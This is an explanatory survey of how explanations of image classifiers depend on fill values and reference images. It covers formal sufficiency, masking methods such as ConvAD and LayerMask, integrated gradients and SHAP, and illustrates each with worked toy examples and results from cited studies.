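Bassan and colleagues trained a separate MNIST network for each kind of sufficiency. The third column below shows how often the label stayed the same under the kind of replacement used in training.

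| Replacement values | Mean size | Label kept | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 23.69% | 96.52% | −1.26% |
| Random | 0.65% | 99.11% | +0.36% |
| Attack within 0.12 | 1.42% | 99.28% | +0.15% |

The explanations contain about 186, 5 and 11 pixels on average. They explain three different networks, each of which had adapted to its own replacement values, so these sizes don't establish that one black background is the hardest test. Bassan and colleagues think that the constant black background probably biased the training strongly towards unusual images.

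For text, the order was reversed. On film reviews, explanations covered 29% of the input when the network replaced the other words with a special mask symbol, and 50% when it replaced them with random words. These networks were based on the language model BERT. BERT's original training included the mask symbol, so the symbol may be a more neutral replacement for BERT than black is for a digit classifier.

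Five pixels are surprisingly few for identifying a digit when the other pixels are random. Training may explain this. The network both selects the pixels and classifies the resulting image, so it could learn to select pixels that encode its answer, even if they show little of the digit's shape. These pixels would still be sufficient for the label, but a person could learn little about the digit from them.

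### Larger networks

Finding the smallest explanation of a neural network is intractable in the worst case for all three kinds of sufficiency. Bassan and colleagues prove that, with a fixed background, deciding whether some set of at most k pixels is sufficient is NP-complete. For robust sufficiency, the problem is complete for the class Σ₂ᴾ, which computer scientists believe to be harder. It involves deciding whether there is a set of pixels for which every permitted filling of the others keeps the label. One run of the classifier can check a candidate set against a fixed background, but checking robust sufficiency requires a verifier, whose task is already difficult. Even approximating the smallest size closely is intractable in general.

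The deletion algorithm avoids part of this difficulty by finding a minimal set instead of the smallest one. It still needs one check per pixel, or 784 for an MNIST digit and 50,176 for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Each check also becomes harder as the network grows. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) presents VeriX+, a successor to VeriX that produces smaller explanations in less time. The paper also suggests adapting parallel techniques from Izza and colleagues, who also work with explanations that hold within a limited distance.

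Running checks in parallel can help because a failed check is final. Several verifiers can each test a different pixel against the current list B, and every pixel that fails goes into the explanation. The pixels that pass need further checks, because two pixels that can each vary alone without changing the label may change it when they vary together.

SST works on larger networks because it doesn't prove that the label holds whatever the other pixels are. Bassan and colleagues trained a ResNet50 on ImageNet with the attack, and its explanations covered 0.46% of the image on average. The network produced each one in about a ten-thousandth of a second, while Anchors took about two minutes per image on an ordinary ResNet50. But with the explanation held fixed, the attack still changed the label of 19% of the images, compared with 11% for the much larger explanations from Anchors. The network's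 accuracy also fell by 4.7%. Training takes twice as much computation because every image is processed twice, and running an attack on each one adds more. A network that is already in use has to be retrained before SST can explain it, and the explanation then applies to the retrained network.

### What a small ε leaves out

A guarantee for every possible image covers many images that no camera would produce, such as half a dog surrounded by coloured static. If the label changes only in such images, the explanation has to include extra pixels to rule out changes that will never occur in use. Limiting each pixel's change to a small ε excludes most of these images, and Wu and colleagues suggest that a suitable ε can keep the counterexamples within the distribution of real data. This seems optimistic, because a verifier may adjust thousands of pixels independently, each in the direction that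 most helps to change the label, and camera noise is very unlikely to produce that pattern.

The limit also excludes changes that do happen. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.12, a white pixel can darken only to 0.88, so no part of a digit can disappear. In the toy picture, for example, the bottom-right pixel alone is a valid explanation of "left" at ε = 2, but if all the other pixels turn black, the picture becomes (0, 0, 0, 2) and the classifier returns "other".

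The same difficulty arises in one of the examples Wu and colleagues use to argue for formal guarantees. They imagine a skin classifier whose explanation attributes a diagnosis only to the patient's lesions, although patients with similar lesions and different skin tones receive different diagnoses. A guarantee for every possible image would expose the error, but one with a small ε might not, because light and dark skin can easily differ by more than ε at thousands of pixels. The lesions could then pass as a robust explanation while the bias went unnoticed.

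The appropriate ε therefore depends on the changes a user expects. Wu and colleagues also tested VeriX on a network for aircraft taxiing. A guarantee with a small ε can cover slight fluctuations in the camera's pixel values, but it does not cover mud on the lens, which can hide a whole region of the picture.

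## One image under several fill colours

Changing the fill value has an unpredictable effect on explanations, unlike enlarging a context set. In *Activation-Deactivation*, Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler explain the network EfficientNet-V2's correct classification of a photograph of an ibex, a wild goat. They hide pixels with four fills: the minimum pixel value, the maximum, zero and the average. Each fill gives a different set of pixels as the explanation, but all four sets consist of small patches of background and contain almost none of the animal. For a photograph of a platypus, the four sets also differ, and all of them miss the animal.

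Each of these sets meets the definition of a single-context explanation, since it restores the label on its own fill. The odd results seem more likely to arise because the fills themselves help to produce the label than because the network recognises an ibex partly by the scenery around it. If scenery were the reason, the same scenery ought to work under every fill, but here the patches differ from fill to fill.

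### No nesting rule for fills

The nesting rule compares two context sets when one contains the other. The set containing only the fully black picture and the set containing only the fully white one have nothing in common. If K includes all maskings, its black-fill and white-fill versions share only the original photograph, provided that the photograph has no black or white pixels. In both cases, neither set contains the other, so the definition doesn't require their explanations to overlap or even be similar in size.

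We also cannot get an explanation that works for both fills by merging one from each. In the four-pixel toy picture, the bottom-left pixel is sufficient on black and the top-right pixel is sufficient on white. Keeping both pixels on black gives (0, 2, 8, 0), where the left column exceeds the right by 6, one short of the required 7. Keeping both on white gives (10, 2, 8, 10), where the difference is again 6, so the merged set fails on both backgrounds. To find an explanation for both fills, we need a new search in which K contains both pictures.

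### How a fill becomes evidence for a class

The classifier labels the whole composite picture, including the fill. Chanchal and colleagues observe that a network shown a solid colour spreads its confidence almost evenly over the classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a patch of rock that is only slightly stronger evidence for "ibex" than for the other 999 may be enough to put "ibex" first.

A fill can also favour particular classes. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "missingness bias" for errors made when a network responds to the hidden regions instead of the visible ones. The study divided ImageNet photographs into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out more and more of them. Once a quarter of the picture was black, a ResNet-50's new labels were largely unrelated to the content. With half of each picture black, the network gave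 a large share of the photographs a few unrelated labels, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It labelled a picture of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were black.

Jain and colleagues found a similar effect when they replaced the black fill with the mean colour of the dataset, one random colour per image, or a random colour for every pixel.

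A vision transformer turns each patch of the picture into a list of numbers called a token. Because each token also records its patch's position, and the transformer can process any number of tokens, Jain and colleagues could delete the tokens of hidden patches and put nothing in their place. The transformer mostly kept its original label. When the label did change, the new one was usually related, as when the flatworm became a sea slug. Blacking out the pixels also did less damage to the transformer than to the ResNet, so part of the advantage comes from the type of network rather than from deleting tokens.

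The colour of the fill and the shape of the hole can each carry information. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, masked the main object in photographs along its outline. When a prairie grouse was blacked out, a ResNet-50 often predicted "black grouse", a related bird that matches the fill colour. The filled hole can also still look like the object it hides, as with sunglasses filled in black or an obelisk filled in grey.

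To measure the effect of shape, the authors cut each mask into quarters and moved every quarter to the opposite corner. This hides the same amount of the image but destroys the outline. If the outline gave no clue, accuracy should be much lower under the intact mask, which hides the object completely, than under the rearranged one. For sunglasses and obelisks, the gap was much smaller with black or grey fill than with their method, which keeps the hidden area out of the computation, so the network was evidently still using the silhouette when the fill was black or grey.

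Training also affects which fill is least harmful, so a grey patch can be close to neutral for one network and disruptive for another. Some training procedures cover random parts of the pictures with grey to make a network more robust. Balasubramanian and Feizi hid squares in random order and averaged the accuracy over all amounts of hiding. An EfficientNet trained with grey patches averaged 0.66 with a grey fill and 0.25 with a black one. A ResNet-50 trained without them averaged 0.24 with grey and 0.18 with black.

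Retraining is one way to reduce the bias. Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet with half of the squares missing, which made it much less sensitive to blacked-out regions, but an explanation of the retrained network may not apply to the original. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) instead leaves the network unchanged and corrects its logits, the raw class scores from which it calculates confidence. A linear correction was enough in its experiments, so the paper calls the bias "superficial", though it adds that the bias may be harder to remove from some kinds of model.

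### Explanation sizes under four fills

For a broader comparison than the ibex and platypus pictures, Chanchal and colleagues used three convolutional networks (ResNet-50, EfficientNet-V2 and RegNetY-12GF) and 150 images each from ImageNet, ImageNet-v2 (a newer test set with the same classes) and PASCAL-VOC. They extracted sufficient sets from the output of ReX, LIME and Grad-CAM.

The table shows the average share of the image that ReX's sets cover when the only requirement is that they restore the label. The last row is for ConvAD, a method that switches off parts of the network instead of filling pixels.

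| Treatment of hidden pixels | ResNet, ImageNet | EfficientNet, ImageNet | RegNet, ImageNet | ResNet, VOC | EfficientNet, VOC | RegNet, VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 5.8% | 9.7% | 3.7% | 8.5% | 4.3% | 1.0% |
| Maximum | 7.0% | 10.3% | 3.3% | 2.7% | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| Zero | 2.9% | 9.3% | 1.8% | 1.6% | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Average | 3.5% | 9.3% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| ConvAD | 7.1% | 16.3% | 7.7% | 2.8% | 8.1% | 12.7% |

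Zero usually gives the smallest or nearly the smallest sets, and the average gives only slightly larger ones. This may be because the two fills look alike. Networks for ImageNet normally receive pictures from which the dataset's mean colour has been subtracted, so a zero inserted afterwards is a dull grey. Neither the minimum nor the maximum consistently gives smaller sets than the other. For ResNet, sets under the maximum fill contain more pixels than those under the minimum on ImageNet, but less than a third as many on VOC. For EfficientNet on ImageNet, set sizes are nearly the same under all four fills.

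LIME's rankings depend more strongly on the fill. For ResNet on ImageNet, LIME's average set covers 5.9% of the picture when the fill is zero and 19.2% when it is the maximum value. Sets are also larger when their pixels must reproduce some of the network's original confidence. At 90% of that confidence, ReX's sets for ResNet cover 11.0% of the picture with the zero fill and 21.8% with the maximum.

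A smaller set is not necessarily a better explanation, because the fill may already supply some of the evidence for the label, in which case the set needs fewer pixels to supply the rest.

Chanchal and colleagues also used the Dice coefficient to measure how much the sets for different fills overlap. For ReX, the average over pairs of fills is between 0.50 and 0.65 on ImageNet and between 0.31 and 0.39 on VOC. So sets from different fills normally share many pixels, but the two animals are exceptions.

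These averages probably overstate how much disagreement the fill causes. ReX starts from random divisions of the picture, and many pictures have several sufficient sets, so two runs with the same fill could also disagree. Comparing such runs would show how much disagreement to expect when the fill stays the same.

Grad-CAM's sets overlap more, with averages from 0.72 to 0.82 on ImageNet, but this is weak evidence about the fills. Grad-CAM ranks the pixels of the unmasked photograph, so the fill doesn't affect the ranking, only how many of the top-ranked pixels are needed. The set for one fill should then contain the set for another. Because this nesting comes from the ranking, the overlap doesn't make the two contexts any less separate.

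The evidence for LIME is mixed. Jain and colleagues ran it on a ResNet-50 with eight fills, made by setting red, green and blue each to its lowest or highest value. They compared the top-ranked squares for all 28 pairs of colours and found agreement hardly better than chance. Chanchal and colleagues found an average Dice coefficient of 0.63 for LIME with ResNet on ImageNet. Jain and colleagues' 2022 test may have been harsher, because pure red and pure blue differ more from ordinary photographs than the average colour does, and filling scattered squares makes a picture look like a crossword. The two studies also trained their networks differently and compared different kinds of sets.

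### Moving an explanation to a new background

An explanation that depends on one fill should fail on other backgrounds. Chanchal and colleagues pasted each explanation onto 100 new backgrounds and measured how often the network gave the original label. They call this proportion the explanation's robustness. It is an estimate of the sufficiency grade β for a context set of these backgrounds, all equally likely. One series of tests used random solid colours as backgrounds, and another used other photographs.

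None of the four fills was the most robust for every network, dataset and level of confidence. Photographs were a harder test than solid colours because the pasted pixels have to change the label the network gives the background, which is usually strong for a photograph and weak for a solid colour.

Explanations from ConvAD were usually the most robust. *Activation-Deactivation* reports an advantage of 30 to 40% over the best fill, with a largest improvement of 62.5%. For the ibex, ConvAD returns the head with its horns. A person would expect this, but the results on new backgrounds are better evidence that the pixels matter to the network, because a network may well use features that people would not.

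ConvAD's sets are larger than those for most fills, and for RegNet on VOC they cover about ten times as much of the image. This complicates the comparison, because a larger piece of an ibex is normally more likely than a smaller one to keep its classification on a new background, whichever method selected it. A fairer test would compare sets of equal size.

Some of the evidence suggests that more than size is involved. Chanchal and colleagues estimated how much of each set one can delete before it loses the label or the required confidence, and they found little surplus in ConvAD's sets for ResNet and RegNet. They also take the low overlap between ConvAD's sets and those from fills as a sign that ConvAD doesn't merely add pixels to the same sets. The Dice coefficient, which measures this overlap, is a poor test of that claim because it is low whenever one set is much larger than the other.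 For RegNet on ImageNet, however, the average sizes imply that the coefficient would be roughly 0.6 if ConvAD's sets completely contained the others. It is actually 0.23, so the claim seems right in this case.

Chanchal and colleagues also checked whether a set from one network restores the label in another. A set that transfers is less likely to reflect a quirk of one network. ConvAD's sets transferred more often than those from any fill. A reduced version of LayerMask, a rival method, also scored highly, but they discount this because its sets leave most of the picture visible. The same caution applies to ConvAD, to a lesser degree.

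### ConvAD: switching off the hidden regions

A convolutional network processes a picture in layers. Each layer slides a small window over a grid of numbers and computes one new number, called an activation, at every position. ConvAD carries the mask through the network alongside the picture:

1. The network receives the original image together with a mask M, which has 1 for visible pixels and 0 for hidden ones.
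2. A convolutional layer computes its activations as usual.
3. For each activation, ConvAD calculates Φ, the share of visible positions in the window from which the activation came.
4. The new mask is 1 where Φ is greater than a threshold τ, and 0 elsewhere.
5. Before the next convolution, ConvAD multiplies the activations by the new mask, which sets those in hidden regions to zero.
6. When a layer changes the size of the grid, for example by merging neighbouring positions, ConvAD changes the mask in the same way. The procedure then repeats until the last layer.

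The threshold τ determines whether the border of the visible region moves. Suppose the window is 3 by 3 and a straight vertical line separates visible pixels from hidden ones. A window centred on the last visible column has six visible positions out of nine, so Φ = 2/3. A window centred on the first hidden column has three, so Φ = 1/3. With τ = 0, both activations are kept and the visible region grows by one column. With τ = 1/2, the border does not move, but an isolated visible pixel has at most Φ = 1/9 and is lost in the first layer. Chanchal and colleagues used τ = 0 in all their experiments so that no visible pixel was lost.

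This setting can leak information from hidden pixels. In the algorithm as published, the first layer takes the original image as input, so an activation just outside the border mixes visible pixels with hidden ones. If an ibex's horn lies directly beside the visible region, a trace of it can get through. Scattered masks leak more than compact ones because they have more border. A higher τ reduces the leakage but also discards some information from visible pixels.

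Chanchal and colleagues prove that a network with ConvAD gives exactly the same output as the original network when nothing is hidden. They present this as proof that ConvAD leaves the network's decision process unchanged. The theorem is weaker than that, because every fill has the same property. The masking formula returns the original picture whenever the mask is all ones. Explanations depend on how the network treats partly hidden pictures, which the theorem does not cover.

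One could also regard the zero activations as a fill inside the network. They are probably less unusual for the network than a black square, because many networks set every negative activation to zero. But they are still one choice of fill, and another method, LayerMask, uses a different one.

An AD-explanation is defined as a set that keeps the label in every possible context, which makes it an abductive explanation. ReX searches only among maskings of one picture, so the sets it finds are not guaranteed to meet this definition. Any set that loses its label on even one of the 100 new backgrounds does not meet it.

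ConvAD requires no retraining, but it needs access to the network's layers, so a user who can reach a classifier only through a web service can't add it. It is also limited to convolutional networks, and Chanchal and colleagues leave transformers to future work.

### LayerMask: filling from the neighbours

Balasubramanian and Feizi developed LayerMask, which they call layer masking, before ConvAD and for the same purpose. Like ConvAD, it carries a mask through the layers and keeps a position if anything in its window was visible, which is the same rule as τ = 0. The two methods differ in how they treat the border of the visible region. Zeros next to bright values create a sharp edge, so filters that respond to edges activate strongly where the picture has none. LayerMask avoids this by filling a narrow strip outside the visible region before each layer. It gives each hidden position next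 to the border the average of its visible neighbours and repeats this until the strip is as wide as the window. Near the end, where the network averages over the whole grid, LayerMask averages over the visible part only.

A ResNet-50 with LayerMask still classified more than 70% of ImageNet pictures correctly when half of the squares were hidden at random. Average accuracy over all amounts of hiding and several ways of dividing the picture was 0.39 with black, 0.44 with grey and 0.56 with LayerMask. Replacing the neighbour averages with zeros reduced LayerMask's average to 0.45, barely better than grey.

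LayerMask also changed LIME's explanations. In a picture of a cat and a dog, LIME with a black or grey fill counted parts of the cat as evidence for "Bernese mountain dog" and parts of the dog as evidence against it. With LayerMask, the scores agreed better with the positions of the animals. Over 512 images divided into squares, the similarity between LIME's scores and the outline of the object was 0.02 with black, 0.08 with grey and 0.25 with LayerMask. Higher similarity is an improvement only if the network relies on the object, which can't be determined by comparing scores with the outline.

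*Activation-Deactivation* reports much less favourable results for LayerMask. Its explanations kept their label on new backgrounds less often than ConvAD's. For ResNet, the tool also found an explanation within a given confidence range about twice as often with ConvAD as with LayerMask. For RegNet, LayerMask found explanations slightly more often, and its sets on ImageNet were almost as large as ConvAD's (6.8% of the picture compared with 7.7%). But those sets were far less robust, which is probably the best evidence that ConvAD's robustness is not due only to the size of its sets.

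ConvAD's strong performance is surprising, because the zero-filled variant that performed poorly in 2022 works in nearly the same way. But the two studies measured different things, and a method could do well on one measure and badly on the other. One study measured accuracy on partly hidden pictures, which shows whether a network can still recognise what remains. The other measured robustness, which shows whether a small set of pixels selected with the help of a method keeps its label when the method is removed and the pixels are placed on a new background.

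### A classifier trained on masked pictures

ConvAD and LayerMask try to make an existing network ignore the masked parts of a picture. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, instead train a new classifier for which masked pictures are normal input. One network produces a mask from the photograph, and a second network, a ResNet-18, classifies the masked result. The masked picture follows the usual formula, except that the mask can take values between 0 and 1 and the fill is random noise with the same mean and spread as the photograph's pixels, so the fill varies from picture to picture.

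The two networks train together. The training rewards correct labels for both the masked and the unmasked picture, and it pushes the classifier to represent the two versions similarly. It also favours smooth masks with most values near 0 or 1. Without this last requirement, the first network leaves nearly everything visible.

| Dataset | Ordinary ResNet-18 | New classifier, unmasked | New classifier, masked |
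|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 75.5% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet | 70.2% | 69.8% | 68.0% |
| Lung CT | 72.0% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| Brain MRI | 88.2% | 87.1% | 86.0% |
| Abdominal and pelvic ultrasound | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% |

The loss of accuracy is small except on CIFAR-100, whose pictures measure only 32 by 32 pixels. Formby and colleagues also cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and placed them in ten other settings, such as forest, desert and beach. The classifier labelled 60.0% of the masked pictures correctly, compared with 57.2% for the ordinary network, which labelled a jay on a beach as a sea lion. This modest gain fits the idea that a mask can remove misleading scenery, although the unmasked version of the same classifier gained almost nothing.

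The masks keep more of the picture than a minimal explanation would. On a sample of 500 ImageNet pictures, the average mask value was about 0.5, so roughly half of the visual information remained. ReX's sets are far smaller, but they restore the label in a network that may never have seen a masked picture. In the medical scans, hiding the large black margins was often enough to meet the requirement for hidden pixels, and the masks were less focused on particular structures. Formby and colleagues add that favouring smooth, compact masks works better for distinct objects than for textures or diffuse patterns.

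They describe the mask as a guarantee of what information the classifier had. This holds for the second network, which receives only the masked picture, but the first network sees the whole picture. The outline of a mask can reveal what is behind it, as in the sunglasses example, so the first network could learn to pass on information about hidden regions through the mask's shape. Pasting the visible pixels into other pictures, with a mask of a different shape, would help test for this.

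If the masked and unmasked predictions disagree, either something outside the mask influenced the unmasked prediction or the noise influenced the masked one. If they agree, the visible pixels are sufficient for the prediction when the rest of the image is filled with that noise. The classifier was trained with this noise as a background, but another fill could still give a different result, and the result applies only to a classifier trained in this way.

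## The reference image in integrated gradients and related heat maps

Integrated gradients, a common way to make heat maps, starts from a complete substitute picture, the reference image, and gradually fades it into the photograph while tracking how the classifier's output changes. The method doesn't hide any regions, but the reference image has the same role as the fill value b in the masking formula. It stands for a picture whose content is missing, and the user has to choose it.

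### From the reference image to the photograph

The gradient for a pixel is the rate at which the output changes when that pixel changes slightly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows why the gradient at the photograph itself can be a poor score. In its example, a network has one input x, and its output equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although lowering x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Image networks level off in a similar way. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) plots the output of the network Inception V4 for the correct class as a photograph fades in. The output rises early and then barely changes.

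Integrated gradients therefore averages the gradient over the whole transition. If x is the photograph, x′ the reference image and f the output for the class in question, the score of pixel i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The expression x′ + α(x − x′) is a blend of the two pictures. It equals the reference at α = 0 and the photograph at α = 1. The integral is the average gradient over all the blends, and a program approximates it as follows:

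1. Create a series of evenly spaced blends. Sundararajan and colleagues find 20 to 300 enough.
2. Calculate the gradient for every pixel in every blend.
3. Average each pixel's gradients and multiply the result by the pixel's difference from the reference.

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the change in output between the two pictures, a property called completeness. In the one-input example with a reference of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average gradient is 1/2. Multiplying it by the difference from the reference, which is 2, gives a score of 1, the entire change in output.

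Completeness can help detect when an approximation uses too few steps, but it holds for every reference, so it is no help in choosing one. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference whose output for the class is near zero, so that the scores divide up nearly all of the photograph's output. They add that the reference should also contain no signal. A slightly altered picture of a microscope can have an output of zero for "elephant", but traces of the microscope could still appear in the heat map. For object recognition they suggest a black image. Random noise would also qualify, but they expect black to show edges more cleanly.

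### A black object on a black reference

A classifier with two pixels shows what the choice does. Brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the output is

f = 2x₁ + 3(1 − x₂)

The picture has a bright pixel, x₁ = 1, and a dark pixel, x₂ = 0, so the output is 5, the highest possible. The gradients are 2 and −3 everywhere, so the scores are easy to calculate.

| Reference | Output for the reference | Score of the bright pixel | Score of the dark pixel |
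|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| White (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Mid-grey (0.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Opposite of the picture (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Each pair of scores adds up to 5 minus the output for the reference. For the same classifier and picture, only the bright pixel matters with a black reference, and only the dark pixel matters with a white one.

A pixel that equals the reference always scores zero, because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero whatever the gradient, so with a black reference, the black pixels of an object score zero. The dark pixel supplies 3 of the 5 points, but the black reference already has those 3, so they are not part of the change that the scores divide up. In a photograph of a killer whale, Sturmfels and colleagues found that the heat map left out the black parts of the animal. They point out that this follows from the purpose of a reference, since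 a heat map shouldn't highlight features that are missing. But black can also be a feature. They compare this to a medical model that uses blood sugar. With a reference of zero, a patient whose blood sugar was zero would get a score of zero for it, although that level would be fatal.

The reference image also determines which pictures the classifier processes. Blending the photograph with black produces darkened copies, and blending it with white produces faded ones. Unless the photograph is a single flat shade, these two sets of contexts share only the original photograph. As with two fill colours, neither set contains the other, and no rule relates the two heat maps.

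### What each kind of reference hides

Every constant colour has the same defect as black, so Sturmfels and colleagues compared several alternatives on ImageNet photographs.

| Reference | How to make it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | Give every pixel the same value | Parts of the object in that colour score zero |
| Maximum distance | Move every pixel to the permitted value farthest from its own | The reference still contains much information about the photograph |
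| Blur | Average every pixel with its neighbours | Smooth areas score low, and fine detail scores high |
| Uniform noise | Draw every pixel at random from the full range | Pixels that happen to match the noise score low |
| Gaussian noise | Add random noise to the photograph | Chance matches again |
| Training images | Average the scores over many training pictures | The scores need more samples to settle |

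The maximum-distance reference is the "opposite" picture in the two-pixel example, where it credits both pixels in full. On a photograph it resembles a harsh negative, in which the outline of a whale would still be visible. The heat map then compares the whale with its negative rather than with a picture that has no whale. A blurred reference fits the everyday idea of missing information better, but blurring does not visibly change the inside of a large, evenly coloured patch, so the body of the whale could still score close to zero.

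Averaging over many references reduces the effect of chance matches. Expected gradients, a method by Erion and colleagues, uses training images as the references. For each sample it draws a training image and a random α and calculates one gradient, and it averages the results over all samples. No colour automatically receives zero attribution, because a pixel that matches one training image will differ from others. But *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that the method often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background. This is plausible, since a patch of sky also differs from what most training images show in the same place.

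Sturmfels and colleagues compared the references by scoring the pixels of 1,000 correctly classified pictures and removing the highest-scoring pixels. The output mostly fell fastest with training images or uniform noise as the reference. The blurred reference did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, so the result depended partly on whether the test and the heat map represented missing pixels in the same way. When the researchers instead removed a box around the centre of each heat map, all the references did about equally well and only slightly better than random scores, perhaps because most photographs have their subject in the middle.

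They also warn against choosing the heat map that looks best. They changed the brightness of the top left corner in images of handwritten digits to encode the correct answer, and a network learned to rely on that corner. A simple edge detector produced an attractive outline of the digit, while expected gradients produced a less convincing but accurate heat map that marked the corner.

Sturmfels and colleagues concluded that each choice of reference depends on an assumption about what it means for a pixel to be missing, and that the assumption is hard to test because nobody knows the correct heat map. They did not name a best reference.

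### Changing the path or the weights

Some later methods keep the black reference and change another part of the calculation. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) changes the path so that coarse structure appears before fine detail. The paper scores heat maps by DiffID, the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve. On ImageNet photographs with a ResNet18, the new path raised the average DiffID from 0.159 to 0.342.

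An older method in the same test starts from a blurred copy of the photograph and gradually sharpens it. It averaged 0.312, but it changes both the reference and the path, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the blurred reference. The early part of the straight path from black may be a weakness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that blends there lie outside the training data, where training doesn't constrain the gradients.

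Removing the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ can make the reference matter less. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, divide the change in output at each step of the path among the pixels, giving pixel i the share

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

where gᵢ is the gradient and τ controls how strongly the shares favour large gradients. At their usual setting, τ = 3, the bright pixel in the two-pixel example gets 16% of the change and the dark pixel 84%. With a black reference the scores are 0.32 and 1.68, and with a white one they are 0.48 and 2.52. The dark pixel comes first both times. The price is an odd use of the word "contribution". With a black reference, the dark pixel gets most of the credit for a change in which it took no part, because it is equally black in both pictures. In their comparison with other methods, Myana and colleagues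 used a black reference for the path-based methods, so those results don't show how much the choice matters for photographs.

### References for medical images and decision boundaries

In medical images, a dark area can be a sign of disease. In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) give the example of pressure recordings from the oesophagus, where disease can appear as an absence of normal pressure patterns. The low values match a zero reference, so the scores vanish where a doctor would look. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues propose using a generative model to produce a reference that shows the same patient's image without the disease. The reference should give a neutral classifier output, look medically plausible and stay close to the original.

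If such a reference differs from the image only in the diseased pixels, all other pixels score zero. Geiger and colleagues also prove that, under certain smoothness assumptions, the error in the scores is at most proportional to the distance between the reference and this ideal one. On three medical datasets, they compared their references with zeros, ones, blur, uniform noise and averages over 50 training images, and report that their own gave more faithful and medically relevant heat maps.

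However, a healthy version of the image can also hide features that the classifier uses. Suppose a classifier recognises a disease partly from a label that one hospital prints in the corner of its scans. A generative model that removes only the disease would leave the label unchanged. The label would then score zero, as a black object does on a black reference, and the heat map would not show that the classifier relies on it.

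*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) uses real images instead of generated ones. To explain why a network found a tumour in a microscope slide, it uses patches from tumour-free slides as the reference. The network represents each patch as a list of numbers. A reference of all zeros may have an unintended meaning, and the dataset's mean tends to favour the more common class. But patches from another slide also differ from the original in ways unrelated to the tumour, and some of those differences could receive a score.

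Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) make a more general proposal in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*. They argue that a neutral reference must lie on the decision boundary, where the classifier's output does not favor one class over another. Many references can meet this requirement. If the two-pixel classifier changes its label at f = 2.5, the pictures (0, 1/6) and (1, 5/6) both lie on the boundary. The pixels score 2 and 0.5 with the first picture as the reference, but 0 and 2.5 with the second, so their order reverses. Morasso and colleagues therefore add a criterion for selecting one boundary point for each picture, but they have tested their method only on synthetic data.

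### Shapley values: one reference or a whole dataset

SHAP scores pixels or regions with Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory. Computing them requires a value for every set of pixels. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) uses the classifier's raw score for the class when only those pixels are visible and a fixed reference replaces the rest. If we start from the reference and restore the pixels one at a time, a pixel's Shapley value is the change in the score when that pixel returns, averaged over all possible orders.

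The contexts are therefore all the maskings of the photograph, whereas integrated gradients uses blends in which every pixel is partly visible. The two methods can give different results even with the same reference. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of a function that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, with a reference of (0, 0) and input values of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, because it determines the output along the whole path. Shapley values give each input 1/2, because the output rises only when both inputs have been restored, and each is restored last in half of the orders. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the preference between these results somewhat subjective.

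A pixel that equals the reference scores zero here too, since restoring it does not change the picture. The choice of reference can therefore affect comparisons between pictures of different brightness. *Feature salience* (2026) used SHAP with an all-zero reference on sets of dark and bright test images. If zero means black, brightening a picture moves its pixels farther from the reference, which can change their scores even if the classifier's gradients stay the same.

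Instead of one reference, SHAP can use a background dataset B. The value of a set of pixels is then an average over the pictures in B:

v(m) = average over b in B of f(x⊙m + b⊙(1−m))

This amounts to a probability over a context set that contains every masking of the photograph with every background in B. The probability determines how much each masked image counts. Shapley values are averages of differences in v, so the final scores equal the average of the scores for the separate backgrounds. If B contains a black and a white picture with equal weight, the scores in the two-pixel example are 1 and 1.5. If white has a weight of 3/4, they are 0.5 and 2.25.

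The nesting rule does not apply to these averages, which can rise or fall as the context set grows. Adding the white picture to a dataset that contained only the black one lowers the bright pixel's score from 2 to 1 and raises the dark pixel's from 0 to 1.5.

Averaging the scores over a dataset of references generally gives a different result from using the dataset's average picture as a single reference, though the two agree for a linear classifier. For example, a one-pixel classifier that outputs |2x − 1| gives 1 for both black and white, and 0 for mid-grey. A white pixel scores 0 with either a black or a white reference, so its average score is 0. With the average picture, mid-grey, as the reference, it scores 1.

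The weights on the references are also a choice. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) argues that references are not equally informative and gives more weight to those it rates as better. This keeps the same set of contexts but changes their probabilities, so the heat map also depends on how one rates the references.

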